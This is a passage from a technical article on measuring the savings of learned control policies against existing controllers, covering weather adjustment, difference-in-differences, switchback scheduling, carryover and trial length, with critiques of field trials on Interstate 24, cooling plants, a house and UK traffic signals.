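Here b is the use that does not depend on the weather. Heating adds h for each degree below T_h, and cooling adds c for each degree above T_c. The evaluator then enters the later period's temperatures to estimate the counterfactual, which is what the old controller would have used, and subtracts the metered use from this estimate.

For the plant above, a correct model has b = 1,000, c = 50 and T_c = 18, so it predicts 1,350 kilowatt-hours at 25 °C. The metered use of 1,282.5 kilowatt-hours is 5% lower, which matches the actual saving.

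The accuracy of the adjustment depends on the fitted slope. Suppose all the baseline days were close to 28 °C, so the model gets the average use right but estimates the slope as 40 or 60 instead of 50. It then predicts use of 1,380 or 1,320 at 25 °C, and the estimated saving is 7.1% or 2.8%. A baseline that covers the full range of temperatures in the later period prevents most of this error.

### How much a run of similar days is worth

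Under the IPMVP, a saving should be more than twice the standard error of the baseline estimate. This can be hard to achieve. In Gallagher and colleagues' industrial case study, the estimated saving was 604,527 kilowatt-hours, with an uncertainty of 57% at 68% confidence. A 68% interval extends about one standard error each way, so the saving was roughly 1.75 standard errors, and a 95% interval would include zero.

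Guideline 14, from the American engineering society ASHRAE, has a simple formula for the uncertainty. With a long enough baseline, it is approximately

relative standard error = 1.26 × (s ÷ E) × √[(1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)] ÷ √n,

where s is the typical daily error of the model, E is average daily use in the baseline period, and n is the number of days in the later period. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between one day's error and the next day's. Such errors are autocorrelated, usually because something the model leaves out lasts for several days, such as a cloudy spell or a week when half the staff are away.

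Autocorrelation reduces the amount of information in a month of data. If ρ is 0.5, 90 days carry as much information as 30 independent ones. With a daily error of 10%, the formula gives a 95% margin of about ±2.6% when ρ is zero, ±4.5% when it is 0.5 and ±7.8% when it is 0.8. A 5% saving is therefore clear when ρ is zero, marginal at 0.5 and undetectable at 0.8.

Gondian and Thiery tested this formula and the alternatives in July 2026 on 3,000 simulated French homes with six years of real weather. They fitted each method to one year and predicted each of the other five, which gave 90,000 trials per method. The homes themselves did not change between years, so a sound 95% interval should have contained the actual annual use in about 95% of trials.

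Methods that ignored autocorrelation gave intervals that were too narrow, and this problem grew as ρ increased. The ASHRAE formula did well on average but became unreliable when autocorrelation was strong. Two methods stayed reliable throughout. The Newey–West correction, which estimates the correlations from the data instead of assuming a pattern, worked for linear models, and Gondian and Thiery's Bayesian method worked for models with unknown change points, like the one above.

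Gondian and Thiery fit the model without autocorrelation, estimate ρ from its errors, and refit only once, because fitting ρ together with the other parameters can make long-run predictions worse. In one example, fitting them together gave a ρ of 0.84. The model then predicted each day very well from the day before, but its long-run error rose from 7.9% to 11.7%. Savings estimates depend on long-run predictions, since no one can observe yesterday's use under a controller that is no longer running.

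These results are more encouraging than those of an earlier test on 537 real commercial buildings, in which the best method's 95% intervals contained the true annual use only 71% of the time. Gondian and Thiery suggest this may be partly because real buildings change between years in ways that simulated ones do not. If so, an owner should expect coverage closer to 71%. Weather normalisation removes the effect of the weather from the estimate, but not the effect of a new tenant or a failing fan.

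### The same season, or a second site

Comparing one July with the next avoids the worst seasonal errors and needs no model, but the two periods can still differ. In the simulated homes, using one full year's average consumption to predict another's gave a typical error of 5.9%. The best weather models reduced this to about 1.2%. A same-season comparison therefore still needs adjusting if the expected saving is only a few per cent. Waiting a year also leaves more time for growth and repairs to affect the comparison.

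Difference-in-differences deals with some of the changes that no one has measured. The evaluator finds a second site that keeps the old controller throughout, and calculates

effect = change at the site with the new controller − change at the comparison site.

This relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that both sites would have changed equally if neither had received the new controller. The estimate depends on whether "equally" means by the same amount or by the same proportion. Suppose a larger plant nearby keeps its old controller, and its daily use falls from 2,000 to 1,800 kilowatt-hours as the weather cools. Comparing the falls in kilowatt-hours gives a saving of 217.5 − 200 = 17.5, or only 1.3%. The first plant's use fell to 0.855 of its earlier level and the second's to 0.90, so comparing proportions gives 0.855 ÷ 0.90 = 0.95, the correct saving of 5%. Proportions work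 here because the cooler weather cuts each plant's use by 10%.

Records from before the trial can show which version fits and whether results at the two sites have usually risen and fallen together, but not whether they would have kept doing so. A second site also does not remove the bias from regression to the mean if the city chose the first site because it had a bad year and the second for convenience.

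### One house, two controllers, two winters

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested each method for a month in an occupied 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana. The house has a heat pump with electric backup heating. Each controller adjusted the thermostat setting every hour. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 am and 20 °C for the rest of the day.

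The baseline was the heat pump's own control system, which followed the occupants' settings. It provided 65 usable days of data between December 2022 and April 2023, interleaved with 23 days of MPC. The 23 usable days of reinforcement learning came almost two years later, in January and February 2025, with no baseline days in that period.

To adjust for the weather, Mulayim and colleagues fitted a line to daily energy use against outdoor temperature for each controller. They made all three lines reach zero at 9.8 °C so that the percentage saving would be the same on any colder day. Each degree below that point added 5.25 kilowatt-hours a day in the baseline, 4.29 under MPC and 4.14 under reinforcement learning. They then repeated the analysis using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, so that a controller would not appear more efficient just because it kept the house cooler.

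| | Baseline | MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable days | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Mean indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3%) |
| Saving, adjusted for indoor–outdoor difference (95% interval) | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2%) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9%) |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied with the temperature | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

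Both controllers probably saved energy, but the trial does not show which saved more. In the first analysis, reinforcement learning came out ahead by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from about 25 points in its favour to 20 in favour of MPC. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 80% of the time. In the second analysis, MPC came out ahead, but again the difference was not statistically significant.

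The reversal suggests that more than half of the saving under reinforcement learning came from a cooler house. The occupants sent three discomfort reports during the learned controller's month. One came on the second day, when indoor temperatures dropped and the controller was still adjusting. The other two came in mid-February, when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that hour. Those two are weaker evidence against the controller, and they show that stated preferences are also only a proxy for comfort. MPC regularly recalculated its penalty for discomfort, while the learned controller's reward used a fixed one, so part of the difference in results reflects that choice rather than the control method.

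The comparison for MPC is also more reliable than the one for reinforcement learning. Baseline and MPC days shared a winter, so the occupants' habits and the heat pump's condition were probably similar. Either could have changed by the reinforcement-learning trial two years later, and neither temperature adjustment would remove the effect. The intervals are probably too narrow, because Mulayim and colleagues used standard regression assumptions, including independent daily errors. If the correlation ρ between consecutive days' errors were 0.5, 23 consecutive days would provide about as much information as eight independent days.

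### What happened to crashes on Interstate 24

The variable speed limits went live on 20 June 2023. Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before with crashes in the year after, so both periods cover every season. They counted a crash as "active" if the nearest sign was showing less than its maximum speed limit at the time, and "inactive" otherwise. They reasoned that a sign showing the maximum cannot warn anyone. A secondary crash is one that follows from an earlier crash, often in the queue behind it. The totals below add the active and inactive rates.

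| Crashes per month | Signs active | Signs inactive | Total | Secondary crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year before | 18.4 | 23.6 | 42.0 | 7.2 |
| Year after | 15.8 | 26.5 | 42.3 | 3.6 |
| Change | −14% | +12% | +1% | −50% |

The paper's abstract gives a 26% reduction in the crash rate. But total crashes rose very slightly while traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5.5%.

The 26% matches the sum of the two changes, 14% and 12%. The logic resembles difference-in-differences, with inactive periods as the comparison site: crashes rose when the signs could not help, so they would presumably have risen at other times too. But percentages of different starting numbers do not add up in this way. The proportional version is

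(15.8 ÷ 18.4) ÷ (26.5 ÷ 23.6) = 0.765,

a reduction of 23.5%. It is also possible to reach 26% by assuming that active crashes would have risen by the same 2.9 a month as inactive ones, to 21.3, and comparing that with 15.8. Growth in traffic is more likely to raise both rates in proportion, so 23.5% is the better figure.

Either way, the estimate is imprecise. If crashes happen independently, a year of data at these rates gives the 23.5% estimate a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 41%. Crashes tend to cluster in bad weather and in queues, so the true interval is wider.

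A more serious weakness is how the study classified crashes in the "before" year, when there were no signs. Zhang and colleagues ran old radar data through the speed-limit algorithm to estimate whether a sign would have been active at the time of each crash, but used the system's actual logs for the "after" year. If the reconstruction wrongly classified two crashes a month as active, the corrected "before" rates would be 16.4 for active and 25.6 for inactive, and the estimated reduction would shrink from 23.5% to 7%. Two errors a month in the other direction would raise it to 37%.

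Errors of that size are plausible. In *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, an evaluation for the state, Gu and Han (2025) used data from vehicles on the road because the old radar data could not fully represent traffic before the signs. They found that peak congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer, which they attribute to the system's cautious settings. If the signs changed how long traffic is slow, they also changed how much driving falls in each column, and crashes per month do not account for that change.

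Inactive periods are a doubtful comparison group because free-flowing and congested traffic may not follow parallel trends. Other nearby corridors would have made a better comparison. Zhang and colleagues mention that crashes rose on those corridors but do not report the numbers.

Even a perfect version of this analysis would provide little evidence about reinforcement learning, because the rule-based algorithm ran the signs until 8 March 2024 and the learned policy controlled them for only about 28% of the "after" year. Zhang and colleagues pooled data from the two controllers to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects. This is a reasonable way to evaluate the signs, but it cannot show whether the learned policy prevented more crashes than the rules it replaced.

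Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary and expect the numbers to change as more data arrive. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the system with a 14% reduction in crashes on the corridor, but omits both this caution and the condition that the signs were active.

### Later counts, smaller effects

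Other crash results for the same road vary with the periods compared and the types of crashes counted. The state's transportation department, TDOT (2023), compared the signs' first two months with the same months of 2022 and found that crashes fell from 272 to 204. Both periods were in the same season, and a drop that large is unlikely to be chance alone, but none of the longer comparisons found an overall drop of that size. *Tennessee DOT Smart Corridor Sees Decline in Crashes* (Roads & Bridges, 2024) reported the department's figure after a year, which was 8.5% fewer crashes that hurt or killed someone.

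| Source | Periods compared | Change in crashes | Change in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDOT | 20 June–20 August, 2022 and 2023 | All −25%, serious −29% | – |
| Roads & Bridges | First year of the signs | Injury and fatal −8.5% | +5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Year before and year after | All +1%, secondary −50% | +6.6% |
| Tennessee Department of Transportation | January 2021–June 2023 and June 2023–December 2024 | Primary −7%, rear-end −10% | +8% |
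| Gu and Han | Before and after the signs | Damage-only −3.8%, rear-end −14.0%, secondary −13.8% | +3% eastbound, +10.3% westbound |

The department's final report compares periods with different mixes of seasons. Days from 20 June to the end of December make up 43% of the "before" period and 70% of the "after" period. If crashes are more or less common in those months, part of the 7% is seasonal.

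Gu and Han's results are probably the best guide to the signs' effect so far, since they avoid the old radar data. Rear-end and secondary crashes, which queue warnings ought to reduce, fell while traffic grew. Secondary crashes fell by 13.8%, much less than the 50% that Zhang and colleagues found, which suggests that the early figure was partly due to luck or a difference in definitions. But the corridor project also extended ramps, added emergency pull-offs and upgraded traffic signals on a parallel road. Peak-hour speeds near one lengthened ramp rose by 19.2%. A before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the signs.

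The project's economic return is also uncertain. Gu and Han estimate that the corridor project returns $1.13 for every dollar spent over ten years, while the department's final report gives a benefit-cost ratio of 4.98. The estimated return also depends on the choice of "after" period, because Gu and Han found that travel times got worse in the signs' first year and improved in the second.

To find out whether the learned policy is safer than the rule-based one, the department would have to alternate the two. Collecting more months of the same data would not be enough, because the rules no longer run the signs. At about 42 crashes a month, split evenly between the controllers, the department would need roughly five and a half years to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference. If it counted only crashes that happened while the signs were active, it would need about 15 years.

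## Switching between controllers on the same site

A switchback experiment alternates two controllers on one site. The learned policy runs the site for an hour, a day or a week, then the incumbent runs it for the same length of time, and they keep alternating until the trial ends. Agricultural researchers used the same idea in the 1930s to compare how different diets affected the same cow's milk yield (Hu and Wager, 2022, *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*).

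Swapping removes most seasonal confounding because both controllers run in every month of the trial. In the earlier cooling-plant example, a 5% saving looked like 14.5% because the new controller ran in a cooler month than the old one. If the plant had swapped controllers daily through both months, each would have run on about half the hot days and half the cool ones. Average daily use would have been about 1,425 kilowatt-hours under the old controller and 1,354 under the new one, the correct 5% saving. A chiller cleaning or a new tenant halfway through the trial would also have affected both controllers about equally.

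### Choosing the schedule

The basic estimate is a difference between two averages:

estimate = average outcome under the learned policy − average outcome under the incumbent

The evaluator can leave out data from the first few hours after each scheduled changeover (the burn-in period) to give the site time to settle.

Strict alternation is the simplest schedule. Swapping daily works well because a week has an odd number of days, so each controller runs on every day of the week once a fortnight. Swapping hourly is riskier because a day has an even number of hours, so one controller would always get 8 to 9 am and the other 9 to 10. Wen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments*, avoid this by changing which controller goes first each day.

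Choosing the controller for each period by coin toss protects against cycles that nobody has noticed. It also allows a test that needs no model of the weather or the plant (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020, *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*). If the controllers have identical effects, each period's energy use would have been the same under any schedule. The evaluator generates thousands of alternative schedules by the same coin-tossing rule, keeps the recorded energy data unchanged and recalculates the difference in energy use between the controllers for each schedule. If only 2% of the schedules give a larger difference than the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test is useless for strict alternation, which has only two possible schedules, one starting with each controller.

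Coin tosses can also give one controller most of the Mondays. A good compromise is to pair consecutive days and toss a coin to decide which controller runs first in each pair. Ten pairs allow 1,024 schedules, and neither controller can run for more than two days in a row.

In *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments*, Xiong, Chin and Taylor (2024) compared candidate switching schedules on a ride-hailing company's past data. Balancing the daily and weekly cycles improved accuracy most, choosing a good average time between switches helped moderately, and fine-tuning the switching times helped only a little. Their best schedule reduced the mean squared error by 33% compared with the company's existing schedule.

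Long blocks are the other extreme. If each controller gets one unbroken month, the switchback has become a before-and-after comparison again.

### Two cooling plants that changed controllers every day

Luo and colleagues alternated controllers daily in both of their cooling trials, which each lasted about three months. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served the complex of shops, apartments and a clinic mentioned earlier.

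The team discarded the two hours after each handover. They sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and by how much cooling the buildings needed, and compared the two controllers only within the same band. They then averaged the differences, weighting each band by the time spent in it:

saving = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

Here, s is the saving in a band, and w is that band's share of the hours. The learned controller saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

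These results are strong by the field's standards. Alternating the controllers removed most of the effect of weather from the comparison, and the bands removed much of the rest. The savings also exclude whatever Trane gained by tuning the old rules beforehand.

Comparing hours with the same cooling load also prevents a policy from looking efficient just by delivering less cooling. If it delivers less, its hours fall into a lower load band, where the incumbent also uses less power. But this comparison would also hide any increase in the buildings' need for cooling that the policy caused.

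Weighting by time may have made the savings look larger than they would on an electricity bill. The learned controller saved most in cool weather and at low load, when a plant uses less power. Suppose it saves 15% during the 60% of hours when the plant draws 200 kilowatts, and 5% during the 40% of hours when it draws 600. The time-weighted saving is 11%, but the plant uses only 8.3% less energy. This discrepancy would arise if the team averaged percentages, which is how they report the savings in each band.

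The season of a test can also affect the measured savings. The published breakdown by band runs from 19 July to 1 November 2021, with a pause in August. Luo and colleagues emphasise that the weather varied over these months, which gave them more confidence that the results would hold all year. The variety helps, but the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load. The team's explanation is that equipment running near its maximum leaves the controller less room to optimise. A plant in a hotter climate would therefore probably save less than these two did.

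A switchback measures the effect only during the months it runs. Hu and Wager give the example of a December trial, which cannot show the effect in July without further assumptions. An owner can partly correct for this by applying the saving measured in each band to that band's hours in a full year, but will have no measured saving for bands that the trial never reached.

### A controller that changes during its own test

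The measured saving grew as the cooling trial went on. Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the model had more data, engineers fixed faults in the software, and autumn weather left more room to save. Alternating the learned controller with the incumbent cannot separate these because all three changed over the same weeks. An evaluator could separate them by freezing a copy of the policy early on and rotating the incumbent, the frozen copy and the current version, though each would then get only a third of the days.

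Because the software retrained itself daily, the 9% and 13% are results of a whole process rather than of any single policy. That process also included continuing repairs by a skilled team and hand-written rules that decided how many chillers to run. The engineers took that decision away from the neural networks because the networks had a horizon of only 15 minutes, while the chillers could switch on or off at most once every two hours. A buyer who received only the final networks would get something the trial did not test.

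The trial may also have understated how well the learned controller could perform. Because the controllers alternated, it could gather its own data on only half of the days, and its results included the 5% of its actions that were deliberate experiments. In permanent control, it would learn faster, but without a research team watching, it might also go wrong more often. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

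A controller can perform much worse while it is still learning. In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) tested four controllers on four laboratory copies of a house's electrical system. Each copy had a real battery and solar panels, and used electric heaters to imitate household appliances and a charging car. The controllers were a set of simple rules, MPC, a decision tree found by an automated search, and a reinforcement-learning policy that was still training. The team rotated the controllers among the houses every day for 48 days in a shuffled order.

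Using four houses with the same imitation household allowed a better comparison than one site could, because the team could test all four controllers on the same day, with the same sunshine and electricity prices. Rotating the controllers among the houses evened out the differences between the houses' batteries and panels. Costs under the rules, MPC and the decision tree were within 0.6% of one another. Reinforcement learning cost 25.5% more.

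That figure is a fair measure of what an owner would have paid during those weeks of training, but it doesn't predict well what the policy would cost afterwards. A few simple rules also did as well as MPC, which is a reason to be cautious about the alternatives.

An evaluator can test a controller that is updated over time in two reasonable ways. Freezing the policy for the trial shows clearly how that version performs, but the version may become outdated as the plant changes. Testing the whole updating process is closer to how the controller will run in practice, but the trial plan must then include the rules for updates, and engineers must record any repairs they make.

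Records matter more as updates become more frequent. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling controller that retrains on site every night at 2 am. The software scores each candidate policy on data from Sundays held back from training. It can swap in a new policy between two decisions, and engineers can restore the old one by copying a file. A penalty keeps each new policy close to the one it replaces, but small nightly changes can still add up over three months. The software records each day's estimated saving with the date and a model version, but that version identifies the model that predicts what the old controls would have used. An evaluator would also need each day's policy version to judge the policy. So far the policy has run only in shadow, on 104 cooling units, and Ali and colleagues say that only an active trial can show whether it does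 better than the existing controls.

### What one controller leaves for the next

The main weakness of a switchback is carryover, which means that each controller starts with conditions the other one created. A building stays cool for a while after the plant stops cooling it, a queue outlasts the signal timing that caused it, and a reservoir stays low until it refills.

Carryover usually makes the controllers look more alike. Suppose a policy would save 10% if it ran permanently, but energy use moves only gradually from one level to the other after each switch. The time constant is the time it takes to close 63% of the gap. With strict daily alternation, the measured saving would be:

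| Time constant | Nothing discarded | First 2 hours discarded | First 6 hours discarded | First 12 hours discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 9.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 hours | 7.5% | 8.6% | 9.6% | 9.9% |
| 24 hours | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The two hours that Luo and colleagues discarded is plenty of time for pumps and pipes to respond, but may be too short for a heavy concrete building. If the building takes a full day to respond, switching controllers daily hides most of the effect, however much data the evaluator discards.

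Carryover can also make a controller appear to save energy when it doesn't. Suppose a plant uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a day under either controller. The learned policy lets the building warm up late in the evening, which saves 30 kilowatt-hours before midnight, but removing that heat takes an extra 30 kilowatt-hours in the first two hours of the next day. If the policy ran permanently, the two amounts would cancel out each day.

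When the controllers switch every midnight, the policy uses 30 kilowatt-hours less in the evening and the incumbent uses 30 more the next morning to make up for it. The policy's days then total 970 kilowatt-hours and the incumbent's 1,030, an apparent saving of 5.8%. Discarding the first two hours of each day removes the incumbent's extra use but keeps the policy's evening saving. If those two hours normally take 50 kilowatt-hours, the totals become 920 and 950, which is still an apparent saving of 3.2%.

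Hu and Wager call this burn-in bias, and their remedy works only with random schedules. When a coin flip picks each day's controller, the same controller often runs two days in a row, so no handover affects the second morning. The evaluator takes the early hours from those second days and the remaining hours from all days. In this example, mornings that follow a day under the same controller use 80 kilowatt-hours under the learned policy and 50 under the incumbent. Adding these to the 920 and 950 kilowatt-hours used in the remaining hours gives 1,000 for each controller, so the false saving disappears.

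Some stores, such as the water in a reservoir, are easier to measure than the heat in a building's walls, which allows a simpler correction. In the earlier pumping example, lifting a cubic metre of water by 50 metres took about 0.182 kilowatt-hours. Suppose the learned policy uses 1,700 kilowatt-hours in a day and leaves the reservoir 500 cubic metres lower than at the start. The next day, the incumbent uses 1,900 kilowatt-hours and replaces that water. The apparent saving is 10.5%. Pumping the 500 cubic metres took 91 kilowatt-hours, and adding this to the policy's total and subtracting it from the incumbent's reduces the saving to 1.0%.

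Ruddick and colleagues dealt with the same problem by making sure the batteries were full at every changeover. This reset is reliable, but it prevents the trial from measuring how well each controller carries energy from one day to the next.

Traffic queues clear on most nights, so switching controllers at 3 am leaves the new one with hardly any queue. Switching at 8:15 am could leave it with a jam that lasts until 10 am.

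### How often to switch

Switching controllers more often gives more comparisons but also more carryover. Theoretical results differ on how often to switch because researchers make different assumptions about how carryover fades.

Bojinov and colleagues assume that the previous controller's effect disappears completely after a known time, the carryover period. An hour of data then counts only if the same controller was also running for that whole period beforehand. In their best schedule, a fair coin toss picks the controller about once per carryover period, and the first and last blocks are twice as long as the others. If effects last two hours, the toss comes about every two hours, however often the plant logs its data. More frequent tosses would leave too few hours that count, and less frequent ones would leave too few independent blocks. Even with the best schedule, only about half of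 the data from the middle of the trial count.

This schedule protects against the worst possible pattern of outcomes, so it suits an evaluator who knows little about the site. An engineer who knows that demand peaks at 8 am can probably do better by balancing the peaks across the controllers.

Hu and Wager assume instead that carryover fades exponentially and never quite reaches zero. An ordinary switchback, with nothing discarded, then improves surprisingly slowly as the trial gets longer. If each block lasts l hours and the trial lasts T hours,

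squared error ≈ A ÷ l² + B × l ÷ T,

where A depends on the carryover and B on the random variation between blocks. Longer blocks shrink the first term, since less of each block is contaminated. But they enlarge the second because fewer blocks fit into the trial. The best block length grows in proportion to T^(1/3), and the typical error shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3). Without carryover, it would shrink in proportion to T^(−1/2). Halving the error therefore takes a trial eight times as long, instead of four.

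Discarding the first hours of each block as a burn-in period recovers most of that loss. The remaining carryover falls exponentially with the number of hours discarded, so blocks can be shorter, and the error shrinks almost as fast as it would without carryover. This works only if the effect in the discarded hours resembles the effect in the others. The midnight example does not meet that condition, and Hu and Wager show that in such cases, when the trial is long, a plain average does better with long blocks and no burn-in. Their correction using the days without a handover avoids having to choose between short blocks with a burn-in and long blocks without one.

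The theory gives convergence rates but not specific settings for an experiment. The right burn-in depends on how quickly the previous controller's effects fade, which is hard to estimate from data. Hu and Wager suggest that discarding half of each block may be reasonable, and recommend first trying candidate designs on partly simulated data. If a plant switches controllers daily, half a block is 12 hours, six times the two hours that Luo and colleagues discarded.

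Wen and colleagues also consider the correlation between neighbouring periods' errors. Suppose two consecutive periods have random errors e₁ and e₂, each with a standard deviation of 10, and a correlation of 0.5. If both periods use the same controller, the errors add up, and the variance of e₁ + e₂ is 300. If the controllers alternate, the estimate depends on e₁ − e₂, whose variance is only 100 because much of the shared error cancels.

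They find that frequent switching works best when carryover is weak and errors are positively correlated, as most were in their ride-hailing data. With strong carryover, whole days or other long blocks work best. With weak carryover and uncorrelated errors, all schedules are equally good in theory, although whole-day blocks did somewhat better in their simulations. They treat separate days as independent, which is plausible for a ride-hailing market that goes quiet at night but less so for a building during a heatwave.

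### How many days a trial needs

The same arithmetic gives the length of a trial. For independent days, the number needed under each controller is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (spread ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If daily energy use varies by 10% after adjusting for weather, and the effect is 5%, n is 2 × 7.84 × 4, or about 63 days under each controller, so the whole trial takes about four months.

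Correlation between days changes this number a great deal, in a direction that depends on the schedule. Suppose each day's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the next day's, 0.25 with the day after that, and so on:

| Schedule | Days under each controller | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|
| Strict daily alternation | 21 | 42 days |
| Random order within each pair of days | 32 | 64 days |
| Coin toss every day | 63 | 126 days |
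| Strict weekly alternation | 118 | 236 days |
| One long block each | 189 | 378 days |

Strictly alternating the controllers needs a ninth of the data that long blocks need. Assigning each day by a fair coin loses the benefit of the correlation between days. Pairing the days and randomising the order within each pair keeps most of that benefit and still allows a randomisation test, so it is the best default where carryover lasts less than a day.

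These approximate figures assume a fairly long trial, equal variation under both controllers, correlation that halves each day, no carryover, and an analysis that accounts for the correlation. An ordinary t-test, which ignores the correlation, would overstate the uncertainty in a strictly alternating trial and greatly understate it in a trial with long blocks. The long-block figure also ignores seasonal drift, which would make a year-long comparison of this kind even worse.

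Planning for 21 days would be optimistic. Strict alternation would need 42 days if the correlation turned out to be 0.2, and 63 if there were no correlation. Carryover increases the number of days further. In the table of measured savings above, a three-hour time constant with no data discarded reduces the measured effect by a quarter, so a 5% saving appears as 3.75%. Detecting it then takes 112 independent days under each controller instead of 63.

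Most building trials are much shorter than this. Of the 12 home heating and cooling trials that Pergantis and colleagues reviewed, only five lasted more than two weeks, and four lasted less than a week. Alternating daily for two weeks gives each controller seven days. With a 10% spread and independent days, that is enough to detect a saving of about 15%, but many reported savings are smaller.

Luo and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the savings in their cooling trials. Three months of alternation gave each controller roughly 45 days, or fewer after the August pause. If the remaining daily spread was 10% and the days were independent, each saving would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. Savings of 9% and 13% would then both be clearly above zero, but the difference between the two sites could easily be due to chance. The team could calculate the real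 spread, and so the true margins, from its own records.

### Trials on streets and at a wind farm

Traffic engineers have recommended switching for years. An article on adaptive signals in Roads & Bridges criticises almost all studies for comparing "before" with "after", often months apart, and recommends randomly choosing which days the system is on or off over a reasonably long period. The measurements also have to be good enough to tell the controllers apart. At a test site in Mesa, Arizona, average travel times from probe cars did not distinguish an adaptive system from ordinary coordinated signals, according to FHWA's *Measures of Effectiveness and Validation Guidance for Adaptive Signal Control Technologies*.

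Greater Manchester has tried something close to a switchback with reinforcement learning. The British company VivaCity makes camera sensors and a traffic signal controller that it trains in simulation. In Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, VivaCity describes an A/B test it was running in 2021 at one Manchester junction, with the controller in charge from 7 am to 7 pm. The company reported early journey time reductions of 30% on key routes.

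UKTIN's *Smart Junctions 5G* (2023) gives more detail on a later trial in Salford, which compared VivaCity's controller with SCOOT, the adaptive system already in place. Cameras measured journey times by matching disguised number plates upstream and downstream of the signals. At two neighbouring junctions, the learned controller ran on a Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, and journey times were 13% shorter than SCOOT's average on the same weekdays over two months. At a nearby pedestrian crossing, it ran on a Friday using 4G and on a Wednesday using 5G, and journey times were 5% and 6% shorter, respectively, than SCOOT's on matching weekdays.

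Matching the weekdays was sensible, but the learned controller ran on far too few days. Even if journey times vary by only 5% from one Friday to the next, comparing one Friday with five others has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so a 5% gain at the crossing could easily be chance. The 13% is less likely to be chance, but one unusually quiet week could explain much of it.

The project's comparison of 4G with 5G shows how much the choice of test day can affect the results. Journey times at the crossing were 3% shorter with 5G, which the report attributes to faster communication at peak times. But the 5G test ran on a Wednesday and the 4G test on a Friday. When each was compared with SCOOT on the same weekday, their results differed by only one percentage point. The 5G connection was also down for long periods. The report recommends collecting more days of data before drawing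 conclusions.

The gain probably also depends on the existing controller. According to Connecting Cambridgeshire, VivaCity's controller in Cambridge produced journey times similar to those of a recently recalibrated MOVA system, another British method of signal control. The same page cites a 23% reduction at a Salford junction in 2021. The streets are different, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the general pattern that learned controllers gain less over well-tuned ones.

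Wind farms are well suited to rapid switching because carryover is short. At 8 metres per second, air crosses a five-kilometre farm in about ten minutes. But the gains from better control are small. Each turbine leaves a wake of slower air behind it, and turning the front turbines slightly away from the wind can steer their wakes past the ones behind. *Collective wind farm operation based on a predictive model* (2022) reports a field experiment in which wake steering raised energy production by 1.0% ± 0.5% in the wind directions where it was active, and by 0.3% ± 0.3% overall. The controller used a predictive model and not reinforcement learning, but evaluating a learned one would pose the same problem. With a 10% daily spread and independent days, detecting a 1% gain would take about 1,570 days under each controller, so an evaluator would have to compare shorter periods with closely matched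 wind.

### Effects that switching cannot measure

Some effects build up too slowly to appear under any practical switching schedule. Drivers may start using a junction that has become faster, but they are unlikely to change their route for a controller that runs every other day. Office workers in a warmer building may eventually bring in fans or complain to the landlord. On Interstate 24, drivers who see too many false warnings may stop believing the signs. That distrust would carry over to the other controller, because drivers cannot tell which controller set the speed limit.

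Wear causes a similar problem. If the learned policy starts compressors more often, the machines also age faster on the incumbent's days, and nobody can tell how much of the repair bill each controller caused. Counting each controller's compressor starts, or its tap-changer movements on a power grid, gives an early indication of wear. Hu and Wager's theory doesn't help with wear that these counts miss, because its assumptions exclude effects that accumulate or persist.

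A controller that needs several weeks to adapt to a site is also poorly suited to daily switching, because it may spend each of its days recovering from the effects of the incumbent's control the day before. Longer blocks help, but a controller that takes a month to settle would need blocks of several months, and seasonal differences would again distort the comparison. To evaluate such a controller, or to measure effects on habits and wear, the evaluator needs to run the learned policy at one site for a long time and compare it with similar sites that keep the incumbent.

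## Comparing controlled places with uncontrolled ones

An evaluator can run the learned policy in some rooms, junctions or districts for months while the existing controller runs the others. Both groups have the same weather and holidays, and drivers and tenants have time to change their habits. If the evaluator chooses the places that get the policy at random, any other difference between the groups is due to chance.

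This design assumes that a controller in one place does not affect results in another. Effects on places a controller does not run are called spillover, and a simple comparison counts them with the wrong sign:

measured effect = change where the policy runs − spillover onto the comparison places

whole effect = change where the policy runs + spillover onto the comparison places

Suppose two neighbouring junctions each delay drivers by 60 seconds. A new policy at one junction cuts its delay to 50 seconds but releases traffic in larger bunches, which raises the delay at the other to 66. Comparing the two junctions shows a gain of 16 seconds, but a driver who passes through both saves only 4. If the delay at the second junction had fallen to 55 seconds instead, the comparison would show a gain of 5 seconds, although the driver would save 15.

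### Heat from the room next door

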